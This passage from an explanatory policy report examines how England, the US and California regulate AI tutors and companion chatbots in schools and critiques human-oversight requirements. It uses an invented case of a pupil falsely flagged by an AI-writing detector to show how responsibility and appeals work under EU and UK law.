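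Teachers should receive reports on how long each pupil uses the AI tutor, how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them, and how personally they engage with it. The reports should not include what pupils disclosed. They also would not reveal the tutor's mistakes, such as expanding a bracket wrongly.

The Department for Education wants reports that don't burden staff too much, but the signs of distress it lists are broad. They include mentions of anxiety, a spike in night-time use and repeated refusal to end a session. A pupil revising for a psychology exam at midnight might show all three without being distressed. The department's standards set no maximum for false alarms and no minimum share of real crises that a product must detect.

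The standards are guidance, although some of the laws they cite are binding. When an MP asked in April 2026 whether schools and parents had to consent to AI features in classroom platforms, the minister referred to the standards (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). The government has more leverage as a customer. *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* announces a programme to develop tutoring tools for schools from 2027, all of which must meet the standards.

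Schools otherwise depend largely on what suppliers tell them. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute objects that schools are responsible for safety while suppliers report on themselves, and that nobody tests whether products work safely in real conditions. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* describes an earlier debate in which ministers agreed only to consider consulting on certification.

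Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the department now plans to run a certification scheme itself and may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. Certification will focus on whether products meet safety requirements. It could show that an alert reaches the right inbox within the agreed time, but a product would presumably pass even if nobody at the school opened the alert.

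### Parental consent and companion chatbots in the United States

Under the US federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a company must get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The law covers services aimed at children and companies that know a particular user is under 13. Parents can later review the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection.

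The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US children's privacy law, strengthened its rules in 2025. A company now needs a parent's separate consent to share a child's information with others unless the service depends on the sharing, and the FTC doesn't accept AI training as meeting that exception. FTC guidance lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the information only for education, so a parent may never see the consent request.

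Consent is a gate in the sense used earlier, but parents give it once, and it concerns data. A parent can agree to let an AI tutor store a child's messages without knowing whether its replies are any good. The FTC can check whether the company obtained consent, but the law doesn't require anyone to monitor what happens afterward. The consent requirement also ends at 13, the age at which many chatbots first officially allow children to use them.

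California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and places its duties on the company that operates the chatbot. The company must have a published procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

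The law doesn't require operators to alert a parent or have a person read the conversation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That count leaves out children in crisis whom the software missed, and it would rise if the software flagged more harmless messages.

SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. This gives a company a reason to test its procedure before something goes wrong, although the family has to prove the violation and the injury. Families have also sued over teenagers' deaths under other laws.

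### When the overseer takes the blame

Requiring a human overseer may make a flawed tool easier to adopt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence doesn't support. He argues that such policies therefore give false reassurance. A school district that would not let software accuse pupils may buy that software once it can say that a teacher decides. If the accusation is wrong, the company and the district can both blame the teacher.

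The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, the blamed person protects the reputation of the technology and of whoever chose it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many accounts blamed the operators, who believed that a valve had closed, but the light on their control panel showed only that it had been signalled to close. A teacher who sees only a detector's percentage has a similar problem, because the screen doesn't show what the teacher needs to know.

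Green's first premise is too strong for some school cases. Eedi's tutors improved many of LearnLM's drafts, and even the Greek teachers partly corrected harsh marks. The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to test, since nobody knows what schools would have bought without oversight. But Broward County defends its detector contract partly by saying that teachers make the decision.

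A good reply to Green and Elish is that a named person with real authority can stop a harmful decision that software would otherwise carry out, and that families can appeal to a person. The Maryland teacher who suspected a pupil because of a detector score changed their mind after two months. That delay is a reason to give families a deadline for an answer and someone to appeal to other than the teacher who made the accusation.

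Green's alternative, institutional oversight, doesn't rule this out. Before adopting an algorithm, an institution would have to justify using it, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this a promising direction for EU law as well. Under Green's proposal, a school would have to test the detector and its teachers' use of it before the first accusation, and could not appoint an overseer as a substitute for that testing.

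### A false accusation that a teacher approves

In an invented case, Amira, who is 14 and has been learning English for two years, writes a history essay that counts towards her final grade. The detector built into the school's AI grader estimates a 91% probability that AI wrote the essay, and the grader proposes a zero. Her teacher, who has 90 essays to approve by Monday, sees the percentage and clicks "confirm". Amira wrote every word herself. The document's revision history shows three evenings of work, but the grader doesn't display that history.

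The teacher was the last person who could have prevented the mistake, by opening the revision history or talking to Amira. The company had already chosen to turn an uncertain estimate into a zero. The school had bought the grader and set the deadline, and it had no rule requiring other evidence for an accusation.

| | EU, once the high-risk rules apply to this grader | England |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Must enable teachers to understand the grader's limits and override it. Authorities can investigate and fine it. | Should support its claims with evidence, avoid unjustified confidence and have a complaints process. These standards are not law. |
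| School | Must give the overseer training, authority and support, monitor the grader and tell pupils about it. | Answers for the decision through its complaints procedure, and for its use of Amira's data under data protection law. |
| Teacher | Has no separate duty under the Act when acting for the school, but may answer to it under national rules. | Answers to the school as an employee. |

Both systems formally put more responsibility on organisations than on the teacher, which gives the teacher some protection from becoming Elish's crumple zone. But the school's record still shows the teacher's name beside the zero. If the school had bought the detector as a separate product for homework, most of the EU duties in the table would probably not apply.

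Neither the EU's system nor England's automatically restores Amira's mark. In the EU, if the zero affects her significantly, she could ask the school to explain the AI's role in the decision. She could also complain to the national authority, which can act against the company or the school but doesn't regrade essays. An appeal against the grade would follow her country's school rules. In England, her parents can complain to the school and, if necessary, have a panel hear the complaint. They can also take a data protection complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office. The Equality Act may also be relevant if the detector wrongly flags pupils still learning English more often than other pupils.

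Data protection law in both places restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and lets people contest them and ask for human intervention. The teacher's click could weaken Amira's position, because the school can say that a person decided. But a token approval isn't enough under UK law, which requires meaningful human involvement, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It's uncertain whether one zero is significant enough for these rules to apply, but a log showing that the teacher confirmed it after four seconds would help Amira's case.

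Amira's quickest remedy is probably still through the school. Her parents should ask in writing for the detector's report, any other evidence against her and the name of whoever will review the decision. Amira can provide the revision history and offer to talk through the essay. If the school accepts that she wrote it, a second teacher should mark it without seeing the detector's percentage or the original zero.
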